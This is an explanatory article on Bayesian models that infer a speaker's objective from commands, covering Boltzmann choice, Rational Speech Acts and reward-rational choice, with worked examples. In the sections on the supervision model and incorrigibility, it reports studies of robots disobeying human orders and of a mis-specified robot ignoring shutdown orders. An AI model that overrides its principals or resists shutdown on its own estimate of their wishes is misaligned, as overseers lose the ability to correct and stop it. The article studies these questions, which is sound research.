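# Commands as Evidence: Bayesian Models of What an Instruction Says About the Speaker's Objective

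## Rewards, Bayesian updating and models of speakers

A command tells a machine what to do, but it is also evidence about what the speaker wants, because people who want different things tend to give different commands. In Bayesian models of instruction, the machine treats the words as an observation, works out which objectives would have made a speaker likely to say them, and updates its beliefs about what this speaker wants. These models draw on older research in machine learning on inferring goals from behaviour, and in linguistics on how listeners get more out of a sentence than its literal meaning.

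Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot at nine in the evening, "Make me a decaf." One robot just follows the order. Another also makes the decaf, but infers from the order that the person would probably like to sleep tonight. The two robots usually behave the same way, but they differ when the decaf tin is empty. The first can't carry out the order and has no other information about what the person wants, while the second can offer herbal tea and has a reason not to offer espresso. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, call the first kind of robot "blindly obedient" and compare it with one that estimates the person's preferences and picks the best action for that estimate.

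### Bayes' rule for an utterance

The second robot tries to learn a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is for the person. Many of the models calculate this number from features. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses mushroom foraging as its example. Each property of a mushroom (green, spotted and so on) has a positive or negative weight, known to the speaker but not the listener, and the reward for picking a mushroom is the sum of its properties' weights.

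Write r for a candidate reward function and u for an utterance. Before hearing anything, the robot gives each candidate a probability P(r), the prior. It also needs a likelihood, P(u | r), the probability that a person with reward r would say u in this situation. Since the likelihood amounts to a small theory of how people choose their words, it also goes by the name of speaker model. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the robot's probabilities after hearing u:

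P(r | u) ∝ P(u | r) · P(r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": multiply the two numbers for every candidate, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen starts out thinking it equally probable that the person avoids caffeine at night or has no preference among hot drinks. Given a choice of decaf or espresso, a caffeine avoider orders decaf 88% of the time and an indifferent person 50% of the time. If the person orders decaf, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.44 and 0.25, which rescale to about 64% and 36%, a modest shift from even odds. A second decaf order the next evening raises the probability that the person avoids caffeine from 64% to 76%.

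Everything in this calculation hangs on the likelihoods, and Bayes' rule has nothing to say about where they come from.

### Noisy choice and the parameter β

The usual source is a formula for imperfect choice. A Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, person picks option o from a choice set with probability

P(o | r) = exp(β · r(o)) / Σ exp(β · r(o′))

where the sum runs over all the options o′ in the set. Better options get more probability, worse ones get less but never zero, and the rationality parameter β sets how sharply the person discriminates. With only two options, the chance of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β · d)), where d is the difference in value between them. For a difference of 1 the formula gives the following.

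| β in the convention used here | The same person in the notation of Milli and colleagues | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99% |

The middle column is there because papers use β inconsistently. Milli and colleagues divide the value by β, so their person becomes perfectly rational as β approaches 0 and completely random as it grows. Later papers on language, including that of Sumers and colleagues, multiply the value by β. The difference makes results easy to misread. The default in Milli and colleagues' simulations, β = 2, looks like a fairly reliable person but describes a rather unreliable one, who is right 62% of the time on a choice with a gap of 1. From here on, β multiplies the value, so a higher β means a more reliable person.

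The 88% in the kitchen example came from this formula, with β = 2 and decaf worth one unit more than espresso to the caffeine avoider. Raising β has a limited effect. Even if a caffeine avoider never made a mistake, one order would raise the robot's confidence that the person avoids caffeine to only 67%, because an indifferent person would order decaf half the time. A longer menu helps more. If the kitchen has five drinks and only decaf is free of caffeine, an indifferent person orders it one time in five. A single order then raises the robot's confidence to 76% with β still at 2, about the same as two evenings of orders from the shorter menu. How much an order reveals depends on what else the person could have ordered, so a robot that is wrong about the available choices will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible order.

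Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so it can't distinguish a person who cares twice as much from one who chooses twice as carefully. Researchers have to fix either β or the scale of the reward by assumption. The formula is still widely used, and a later framework called reward-rational choice applies it to many kinds of human feedback.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour and a model of its surroundings, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) worked out early methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also identified its central difficulty, which they call degeneracy, that a large set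 of reward functions will fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since nothing the agent does could then be a mistake. To choose among the rewards that fit, they used a heuristic that picks one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidate rewards and attach probabilities to them. They give a small example in which an expert keeps heading for one state, from which chance either moves it to one of two others or leaves it where it is. The reward may lie in that state, or the expert may go there to reach one of the other two. Watching for longer doesn't show which is true, and a method that returns a single answer hides this ambiguity. Their likelihood applies the Boltzmann formula to each observed action and multiplies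 the results together. The value of an action includes the reward that can follow from it later. Their version of β multiplies this value, and they describe it as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Knowledge of the domain goes into the prior, which can, for instance, favour rewards near zero if most states matter little.

This can be extended to commands by having the robot treat a person's naming a drink as if they had chosen it. Milli and colleagues model orders in this way, but doing so overlooks a difference between acting and speaking. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is just doing the task and would behave the same way unobserved, whereas people choose their words for the listener.

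### The Rational Speech Acts framework

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation is a form of rational, cooperative action, and that listeners work backwards from what a speaker said to what a cooperative speaker must have meant by it. The Rational Speech Acts framework, or RSA, puts numbers on this idea. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set it out as a short chain of imagined people. At the bottom is a literal listener, L0, who knows what the words mean and nothing more. A speaker, S1, chooses words with that listener in mind. A pragmatic listener, L1, hears the words and reasons about the speaker. With w for a possible state of the world:

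L0(w | u) ∝ [1 if u is true of w, otherwise 0] · P(w)

S1(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln L0(w | u) − cost(u)

L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) · P(w)

The second line is the Boltzmann formula again, with utterances as the options. An utterance is valuable to the speaker if it would lead the literal listener to the truth, and less valuable if it is long or awkward to say. The third line is Bayes' rule, with the second line as its likelihood.

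The standard illustration is the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies", which most people take to mean that Alex did not eat them all. The sentence doesn't logically imply this, since someone who ate all the cookies also ate some of them. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the case with four cookies, the possible utterances "all", "some" and "none", and equal prior probabilities for every number from zero to four. On hearing "some", the literal listener rules out zero and gives each of the other numbers a probability of 0.25. If Alex ate all four, the literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.25 after hearing "some". With β = 1 and no utterance costs, a speaker who knows that Alex ate all four chooses in proportion to these probabilities, saying "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. A speaker who knows that Alex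 ate one, two or three can only say "some". The pragmatic listener therefore gives one, two, three and four cookies weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, and the probability that Alex ate all four falls from 25% to 0.2 / 3.2, or about 6%. With β = 2, it falls to about 2%.

The inference came from what the speaker could have said but didn't, so it required no special rule about the word "some", and it changes when the alternatives change. If "two" and "three" are also available, a speaker who knows the exact number has less reason to say "some", and people in experiments rate "some" as a less natural description of a small set when number words are available. The inference also depends on the prior. If the listener is already convinced that Alex always finishes the plate, "some" lowers the probability of "all" but, as Degen notes, can still leave it the most likely answer. Similarly, a robot with very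 firm expectations about its owner would be hard to convince otherwise.

The framework describes listeners in simple settings quite well. Goodman and Frank report an experiment in which participants divided 100 dollars among the objects a speaker might be referring to, and their average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. In another, people inferred "not all" from "some" less strongly when the speaker had seen only part of the evidence, which the model also predicts. There is less evidence about speakers, because most of the studies test what listeners conclude. Real speakers often say more than the model predicts they need to, perhaps because they don't trust the listener to draw the inference. For a machine that learns from commands, the speaker side matters more, because the speaker model is its likelihood. Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener whose model of the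 speaker is wrong will draw wrong conclusions.

Sumers and colleagues adapt RSA to objectives by replacing the unknown state w with an unknown reward r. Their speaker wants the listener to do the right thing, rather than believe the right thing as in standard RSA, and so values an utterance by the reward that the listener's resulting actions will earn. Their literal listener performs the action an instruction names, or acts at random if that action is not available. The first kitchen robot, faced with the empty tin, is a listener of this kind. Their pragmatic listener infers which reward would have made the instruction worth giving.

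### From actions to rewards that outlast the command

Systems that turn English commands into robot plans go back at least to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU program of 1970. For a long time, researchers aimed to translate a sentence into the right sequence of movements, without considering the speaker's reasons. A late example is the robotic forklift that Tellex, Kollar and colleagues described in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (2011). They showed 45 people videos of a simulated forklift at work and asked for the command that would have produced each action. They used these commands to train a model that breaks a sentence such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck" into parts, matches each part to an object, place or movement (a process called grounding), and searches for the most probable combination. The model estimated which pallet the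 speaker meant, but not why the speaker wanted it moved. New viewers then watched the forklift carry out commands it had not been trained on, and judged 47% of them correctly executed. They accepted 91% when the researchers paired a command with the video that had originally prompted it. The system could not handle commands such as "Don't pick up the pallet."

A movement sequence is also tied to one layout. If the truck is moved, the plan becomes useless, although the command still makes sense. Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, proposed mapping commands to reward functions instead. In their simplified world of coloured rooms, "Push the star into the green room" would correspond to a reward of 1 when a star-shaped toy is in a green room and −1 otherwise, and a planner works out the moves for the given layout.

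The simplest version of their system applies Bayes' rule to utterances. It learned from six sentences, for two tasks, how probable each word is under each reward, and scored a new sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. "Go to green room" scored 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the reward for going to the green room and 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ under the reward for taking the star there, which with equal priors makes the right answer more than 99% probable. But "Go with the star to green" scored 2.10 × 10⁻⁵ under the first reward and only 8.25 × 10⁻⁷ under the second, because "go" had mostly occurred with the first task. The wrong reward therefore had a posterior of about 96%, and the agent left the star behind. The updating was correct, but the speaker model wrongly treated the words in a sentence as unrelated.

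MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues later introduced better language models, first in *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014) and then in a full robotic system, described in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015). The 2015 paper showed that what the system had learned carried over to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions from the one used in training. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), which addresses the same problem, describes their method as machine translation into logical expressions that also serve as reward functions.

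In all of this work, the reward is still the task that the command names. Once the star is in the green room, the agent discards that reward and starts afresh with the next command. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has picked out one flight, but has also given some evidence of liking JetBlue, and that preference will still be there on the next trip, when different flights are on offer. The paper's booking agent therefore uses its posterior after one booking as the prior for the next, and in time it can choose a flight without being told which.

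## Orders modelled as noisy choices of the robot's action

A booking agent that can pick a flight by itself can also overrule a customer who names one, and sometimes it should. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should yield when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. In their simple model, a robot weighs each order against everything it has learned from earlier orders.

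### The supervision model

One person supervises one robot over many rounds. In each round, both can see a new set of actions and the features of each one. The person orders one action, and the robot then carries out either that action or a different one. The order affects the world only through what the robot does next. The two share the same reward, so neither gains by misleading the other.

The reward for an action a is, as in the mushroom example, a weighted sum of its features:

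r(a) = θ · φ(a)

Here φ(a) is the list of the action's features and θ is the list of their weights. θ is fixed and known only to the person. The person chooses which of the robot's actions to order, with probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula.

The robot uses this formula as its likelihood. After each order, it estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest reward under that estimate. The estimate can be the posterior mean, which averages the candidate weights according to their probability, or the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. A blindly obedient robot does what the person ordered without estimating θ.

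Milli and colleagues track two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot takes the action the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any gain has to come from rounds in which it disobeys. The advantage can also be negative, which means the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

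The model grew out of a simpler one in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot with a single plan can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Waiting is worthwhile if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good and the person is a decent judge of it. A robot that is certain of the reward has no reason to wait for someone who sometimes errs. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. That game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In the supervision model, orders reduce the uncertainty, so the robot's readiness to obey changes as it receives more of them.

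### Coffee and tea

Suppose a drinks machine serves coffee and tea. Each user gets one more unit of reward from the drink they prefer, and the odds that a new user prefers coffee are 1 to 9. The new user orders coffee.

With β = 1, a coffee drinker orders coffee 73% of the time and a tea drinker orders it 27% of the time. The ratio is e (about 2.72), so each order for coffee multiplies the odds that the user prefers coffee by e. With β = 3, the multiplier is e³, or about 20. The machine does best on average by serving the drink the user is more likely to prefer, so it should switch to coffee once the probability that the user prefers coffee passes one half.

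| Orders for coffee so far | Probability that the user prefers coffee, β = 1 | Machine serves | Probability that the user prefers coffee, β = 3 | Machine serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | (no order yet) | 0.10 | (no order yet) |
| 1 | 0.23 | tea | 0.69 | coffee |
| 2 | 0.45 | tea | 0.98 | coffee |
| 3 | 0.69 | coffee | 0.999 | coffee |

At β = 1, the user has to order coffee three times before the machine serves it. Each order for coffee raises the log odds that the user wants coffee by β, and each order for tea lowers them by β, so three orders from this user carry as much evidence as one from a user with β = 3. The machine serves coffee once orders for coffee outnumber orders for tea by more than ln 9 / β, which is about 2.2 at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the setting Milli and colleagues use by default, the lead has to reach five.

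Someone who asks for coffee twice and gets tea both times will think the machine is broken, even though it is working correctly according to the model.

### Why acting on the estimate beats obeying

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the best possible robot acts on the posterior mean of the reward weights, and that its autonomy advantage is at least zero in every round. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights. The action that looks best under the posterior mean therefore has the highest expected reward, given everything the robot has heard. The robot can always choose the ordered action, so on average it can't do worse this way than by obeying.

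In the drinks machine example with β = 1, a machine that obeys the first order serves the right drink 73% of the time. A machine that always serves tea is right 90% of the time, because nine in ten users prefer tea. Its autonomy advantage in the first round is therefore 0.17, and its obedience is 68%, the share of users whose first order is for tea.

That advantage is an average over users, and not all of them benefit. Compared with an obedient machine, tea drinkers gain 0.27 each in the first round because the machine corrects their mistaken orders, while coffee drinkers lose 0.73 each because it ignores their correct ones. The guarantee also requires a correct prior. If half of all users prefer coffee but the machine still starts from odds of 1 to 9 for coffee, it serves the right first drink 50% of the time, whereas obeying would be right 73% of the time.

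With enough orders, the prior stops affecting what the robot does. Theorem 2 applies to any robot whose estimate of θ converges to the true value as orders accumulate. Such a robot eventually takes the best action every round. Its autonomy advantage then reaches its maximum, the gap in value between the best action and the person's average order, and its obedience settles at the probability that an order is the best one available. For a coffee drinker with β = 1, the robot ends up serving coffee every time, even when the person orders tea. It obeys 73% of orders and gains 0.27 per round over an obedient robot. Because θ is fixed in the model, a tea order counts as a mistake even if the person wanted tea that day.

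The maximum advantage is larger for people who give worse orders, since there is more to correct, and it is zero for a person who never errs. By Theorem 3, the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person is perfectly rational, every order is best under the true weights. The robot can then discard every candidate θ under which any order so far would have been a mistake. The latest order is best under all the remaining candidates, so it is also best under their average, and the robot obeys. Conversely, a robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero in every round. The best robot's advantage approaches the maximum, provided that its prior gives the true weights some probability. If the best robot always obeys, the maximum must therefore be zero, which means that the person's orders were already the best ones.

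No real person is perfectly rational, so the theorem implies that the best robot will at some point disobey anyone, if its model of that person is correct.

### Giving the first order the benefit of the doubt

Exact Bayesian inference takes a lot of computation when there are many features, so a practical robot may have to use an estimate that takes less. By Theorem 2, such an estimate does no harm in the long run if it converges on the truth. The theorem doesn't describe the robot's early behaviour, when refusing orders might alarm its owner most, but Theorem 4 covers the first order.

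Milli and colleagues call an order "undominated" if some set of weights would make it the best action. A robot of this type won't follow any other order. Suppose a café robot scores coffees by size alone, with one weight. The large cup is best if the weight is positive, and the small cup is best if it is negative. No weight makes the medium cup the single best choice, so the robot will treat every order for a medium as a mistake, even though people often order medium coffees.

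A maximum-likelihood robot follows any undominated first order. Scaling up a set of weights under which the order is best widens the differences in value between the actions, so the probability of the order climbs towards 1. It never reaches 1, so the likelihood has no maximum unless the size of the weights is capped. With a high enough cap, some permitted weights give the order a probability above one half, and the maximum-likelihood weights must give it at least as high a probability. An action that the person would choose more than half the time must have the highest reward, so the robot carries it out. So if any robot that acts on an estimate would obey the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too.

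A robot with a prior offers no such assurance. The drinks machine with β = 1 refuses the first order for coffee, even though one user in ten prefers coffee. A maximum-likelihood machine ignores the 1 to 9 prior odds and serves the coffee, because coffee drinkers are more likely to order it. If the prior was right, ignoring it loses 0.17 of reward in the first round. Milli and colleagues think this loss is worth accepting early on. They also point out that a robot can obey for a fixed number of rounds before acting on its estimate, without lowering the advantage it eventually reaches.

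The owner of a maximum-likelihood robot is guaranteed obedience only for the first order. After two orders for coffee and one for tea, the robot serves coffee.

### Obedience falls as the robot learns

The paper's simulations use ten actions and ten features. Each run starts by drawing the person's weights from a standard normal distribution, and each round draws new features for every action from the same distribution. The simulated person has β = 0.5 in the convention used here, and the robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate.

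With these settings, the best of the ten actions is worth about 4.7 on average, the second-best is worth about 1.7 less, and an action picked at random is worth 0. If there were only two actions, with a gap of 1.7 between them, a person with β = 0.5 would order the better one 70% of the time. The simulated person sometimes orders one of the other eight actions as well, so they miss the best action quite often.

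At first the robot obeys nearly every order. Over 100 rounds, its obedience drops towards the share of orders that are the best available, and its autonomy advantage rises to its maximum. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, presents the same experiment with a formula that multiplies the reward by β. It still gives β as 2, which appears to be left over from the original paper's notation.

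Milli and colleagues also varied the person's reliability, from β = 1 to β = 0.1. When the person is less reliable, the autonomy advantage ends up higher but takes longer to get there, and in early rounds it can be lower than with a more reliable person. This is awkward for anyone hoping to use such a robot to protect people from their own mistakes, because the robot learns least from the orders of the people who would gain most from correction.

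How far obedience falls also depends on where it starts. A maximum-likelihood drinks machine begins at 100% obedience and falls to 73%, a level determined by the person's error rate. The machine that uses the prior begins at 68% and rises to the same level, because it at first refuses the coffee drinkers and later learns who they are. The fall in the simulations therefore comes partly from giving the robot no prior, and a robot that starts with a strong one could become more obedient as it gets to know its owner.

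The off-switch results explain why the final level is below 100%. The robot deferred to a fallible person because it was uncertain, and learning removes that uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion for a robot that first hears about the person's preferences and then decides whether to leave its off switch working. The paper proves that the robot never disables the switch when the person is fully rational, but that it must remain uncertain to leave the switch alone when the person is imperfectly rational.

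### What the model takes for granted

The robot in Theorem 1 knows β, which measures the person's reliability. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot that overestimates this reliability gives orders too much weight and obeys too much, while one that underestimates it obeys too little. A wrong β doesn't change which action the maximum-likelihood robot chooses. Only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so the error scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The maximum-likelihood drinks machine, for example, serves whichever drink the user has ordered more often, whatever value of β it assumes. A wrong β does affect a robot with a prior, because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh the prior.

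Overestimating β does more harm here than underestimating it. Suppose the drinks machine assumes β = 3 and the user's true β is 1. It obeys the first order and is right 73% of the time, when serving tea would have been right 90% of the time. If it assumes 1 and the true value is 3, it serves tea to everyone and is right 90% of the time, when obeying would have been right 95% of the time. The loss in accuracy from overestimating β is about three times as large. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks, where the robot learned from demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals instead of orders. Overestimating β made the robot overconfident and sometimes led to serious mistakes, while underestimating it did less harm. They advise guessing low when no good estimate is available.

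For a robot that takes orders, this advice conflicts with Milli and colleagues' recommendation that robots err on the side of obedience while their models are still imperfect, because a low guess for β makes a robot with a prior less obedient. It is better to measure β than to guess it. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a known reward to pursue and seeing how well they pursued it. Four practice rewards with five pieces of feedback each were enough for their simulated robot to do about as well as one that knew the true β.

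Even a correct β is of limited use if people's mistakes are systematic. The model assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, so three orders for coffee count three times as much as one. If the user orders coffee every morning because they misread the same label, the second and third orders add no information, but the machine still counts them. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that robots that assumed Boltzmann noise inferred a simulated person's reward far less accurately than robots that knew how the person's decisions went wrong. One case was a short-sighted driver. Knowing the right type of error recovered much of the lost accuracy, even when the details were wrong. But Ghosal and colleagues report that the Boltzmann formula works reasonably well for many systematic biases if β is fitted to the person. The safest reading of the two papers is that the worst case is using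 a default β for a biased person.

The supervision model also assumes that the person knows exactly what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its model, the person learns which options are rewarding only by trying them, and the robot sees the choices but never the rewards. A person who makes better choices alone is then not always easier to help, because someone who chooses less well can reveal more to the robot about what they have just learned. In other models, disobedience arises because the robot and the person have different information. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) studies an assistant of this kind, which may override an instruction to prevent harm. One danger Hornig identifies is a "safety trap", in which the assistant avoids harm forever but never achieves what the person wanted.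 In the supervision model, the robot has no private knowledge of any danger, and it can refuse an order only because the order fits badly with the other orders or with the robot's prior.

Each order in the model also names a single action, and the robot always knows which one. The model can't represent orders like "something warm" or "no milk, ever". It also ignores wording, so it treats a mumbled "coffee" as the same evidence as "coffee, please, I was up all night". The later reward-rational choice framework lets the options a person chooses from differ from the robot's actions.

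All the theorems assume that the true reward is among those the robot considers. If the robot's model lacks a feature that the person cares about, sensible orders look like mistakes and the robot disobeys too much, however many orders it hears. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a single programming error can do. In one example, a risky path is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe path is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky path at either 2 or 54. Orders can change which value it believes, but both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky path whatever the person says. This leads to disaster in only 5% of cases, but the average outcome is then −1.05 at best, however the person gives orders. Adding an option to order a shutdown doesn't help, since the faulty robot weighs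 that order like any other. Carey takes this as a reason to make robots obey some orders whatever they believe.

Finally, the rounds are separate. The robot's current action doesn't affect which actions will be available later, so its best plan is to take the best action in each round. In the full model, actions have later consequences, so the person chooses orders by their long-run value, and the robot needs to know how heavily the person discounts the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that inference with the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β but is not robust to even a small error in the discount rate.

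Because the rounds are separate, the person in the model also never reacts to what the robot does. The probability of each order depends only on θ and the available actions, so a coffee drinker who has just been handed two unwanted cups of tea is as likely to order coffee as they were at the start. A real coffee drinker would object. The robot also gives a third order the same weight as the first, even though an order given after two refusals is much less likely to be a slip.

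## The reward-rational choice model and its treatment of language

In the supervision model, a person can only order the robot to take one of its available actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, remove this restriction by letting the person say a sentence, push the robot's arm, press its off switch or show it what to do. The robot treats each of these as a noisy choice among the things the person could have done.

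### Options and what they stand for

The robot needs to know two things about a piece of feedback. One is the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have chosen. The other is the grounding ψ, which maps each option c to a course of action for the robot, or to a probability distribution over several. The robot needs the grounding because a reward function scores courses of action, and a sentence has no reward of its own. Write R(c) for the average reward of the courses of action that c stands for. The Boltzmann formula then becomes

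P(c | r, C) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, whatever kind of feedback the person gave.

| What the person does | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two courses of action | The two on offer | The one they pick |
| Demonstrates the task | Every possible course of action | The one they show |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there for good, or carrying on |
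| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| Says something | Every sentence that makes sense in the setting | Any course of action that fits the sentence, all equally probable |

In a comparison, the person sees all the options, but in most other cases the choice set is implicit and the robot has to guess what was in it. Some evidence comes from people who aren't trying to communicate. Jeon and colleagues count the state of a room as a choice too, because if the shoes by the front door stand in a neat row, somebody took the trouble to line them up. They present the model mainly as a way to unify earlier methods, though they had to alter a few slightly to make them fit.

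### When the person never errs

In the limit of high β, a choice amounts to a set of inequalities:

R(c) ≥ R(c′) for every option c′ in the choice set

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two, and the robot discards one side. This makes the arithmetic easy, but one mistake by the person can permanently rule out the true reward.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model in this limit to work out which feedback a teacher should give. A comparison yields one inequality, while a demonstration yields one for every alternative the person passed over. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations therefore narrowed down the reward most and emergency stops least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons do best because they can compare any two courses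 of action, whereas a demonstration only shows that one course of action is at least as good as the others from the same starting point.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if that environment never forces a choice between the things that matter. Their method first picks a varied set of environments, then the feedback. In simple gridworlds (maps of squares that a simulated robot moves across), it led to zero regret on layouts that the teacher had not used, meaning that the robot lost no reward by acting on what it had learned instead of on the true reward. The study covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, but not language.

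### Why assume Boltzmann choice?

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the robot knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by an average of ε. Many probability distributions over choices fit this. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the robot should assume the most spread-out one, because any other would add an assumption the robot has no grounds for. The Boltzmann formula gives that distribution, and each value of ε corresponds to exactly one β. With two options whose values differ by 1, an average shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0, 0.27 gives β = 1, and 0.12 gives β = 2.

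This makes the formula a reasonable default for a robot that knows little about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way, or a reason to expect the same β in different situations. If the two options differ by 10 instead of 1, a person with the same average shortfall of 0.27 has a β of only 0.36.

### "Go to the goal"

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the model with a gridworld in which a robot has to get past a rug to reach a goal. The reward has three weights, for reaching the goal, going on the rug and getting the rug dirty. This section uses a simpler version without the dirt, in which the robot can go around the rug to the goal, cross the rug to the goal, or stay put. The person may care about reaching the goal (worth 1), keeping the robot off the rug (worth −1 if it crosses), or both.

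| What the person cares about | Around the rug | Across the rug | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal and rug | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rug only | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The person says "Go to the goal." Two courses of action fit this sentence, so its value is the average of their values: 1 to someone who cares only about the goal, 0.5 to someone who cares about both the goal and the rug, and −0.5 to someone who cares only about the rug. Suppose the only other thing the person could have said is "Stay where you are", which is worth 0 to everyone. With β = 2, the three kinds of people would say "Go to the goal" 88%, 73% and 27% of the time. If the robot initially considered them equally probable, its posterior is 47% for goal only, 39% for goal and rug, and 14% for rug only.

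If a third sentence, "Go around the rug to the goal", is available and is worth 1, 1 and 0, everyone becomes less likely to say "Go to the goal", and the three probabilities fall to 47%, 24% and 16%. The fall is steepest for the person who cares about both, because the new sentence is just what that person would want to say. The posterior after "Go to the goal" therefore shifts to 54%, 28% and 18%. The person says the same words in both cases, but in the second case the robot also learns from the fact that they didn't mention the rug.

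A listener uses the same kind of reasoning to infer "not all" from "some of the cookies". Jeon and colleagues call their treatment of language equivalent to RSA. This is slightly too strong, because their speaker, like the one in Sumers and colleagues' model, cares about what the robot does rather than what it believes.

The formula also lacks RSA's cost term, so in the model, someone who cares only about the goal is equally likely to say "Go around the rug to the goal" and "Go to the goal", since both are worth 1 to them. A real person who didn't care about the rug would rarely mention it. Jeon and colleagues mention that the model could be extended to include the person's effort.

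### Several kinds of feedback in one posterior

Because every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying the likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. This requires the pieces of feedback to be independent once the reward is fixed.

Suppose the person in the rug example says "Go to the goal" when all three sentences are available, and later demonstrates the route around the rug. On another day, the person switches the robot off as it is about to step onto the rug. With β = 2 throughout, the robot's posterior is as follows.

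| Evidence | Goal only | Goal and rug | Rug only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the goal" | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Demonstration | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Switch-off | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| All three | 14% | 52% | 34% |

Taken alone, the sentence suggests the person doesn't care about the rug, and the switch-off alone suggests they don't care about the goal. The best explanation of all three events together is that the person cares about both.

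Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) do this on a larger scale in *MAVRL*. They train a neural network to estimate the reward of each action, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. They use Boltzmann likelihoods for demonstrations and comparisons. For stops, they replace the choice between "off" and "carry on" with a model in which the person becomes more likely to step in as the robot's mistakes add up.

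The results are scored on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward. In a gridworld with a cliff, demonstrations alone scored 80 and all four kinds of feedback together scored 100. But in a simulated moon landing, using all four kinds instead of demonstrations alone lowered the score from 116 to 94. All of the feedback came from simulated people, and none of it was verbal.

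*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) comes a little closer to language. It uses the same model and includes "descriptive" feedback, in which a person assigns a value to a specified situation and action. The grounding is every step that matches that situation and action. Giving this feedback is more like filling in a form than talking, so the robot doesn't have to work out what a sentence refers to.

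### The choice of feedback is evidence too

A person who switches a robot off could often have told it what to do instead. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback the "meta-choice" and also model it with the Boltzmann formula. The person first picks a kind of feedback according to the reward they expect from using it, with a separate rationality parameter β₀, and then picks an option of that kind.

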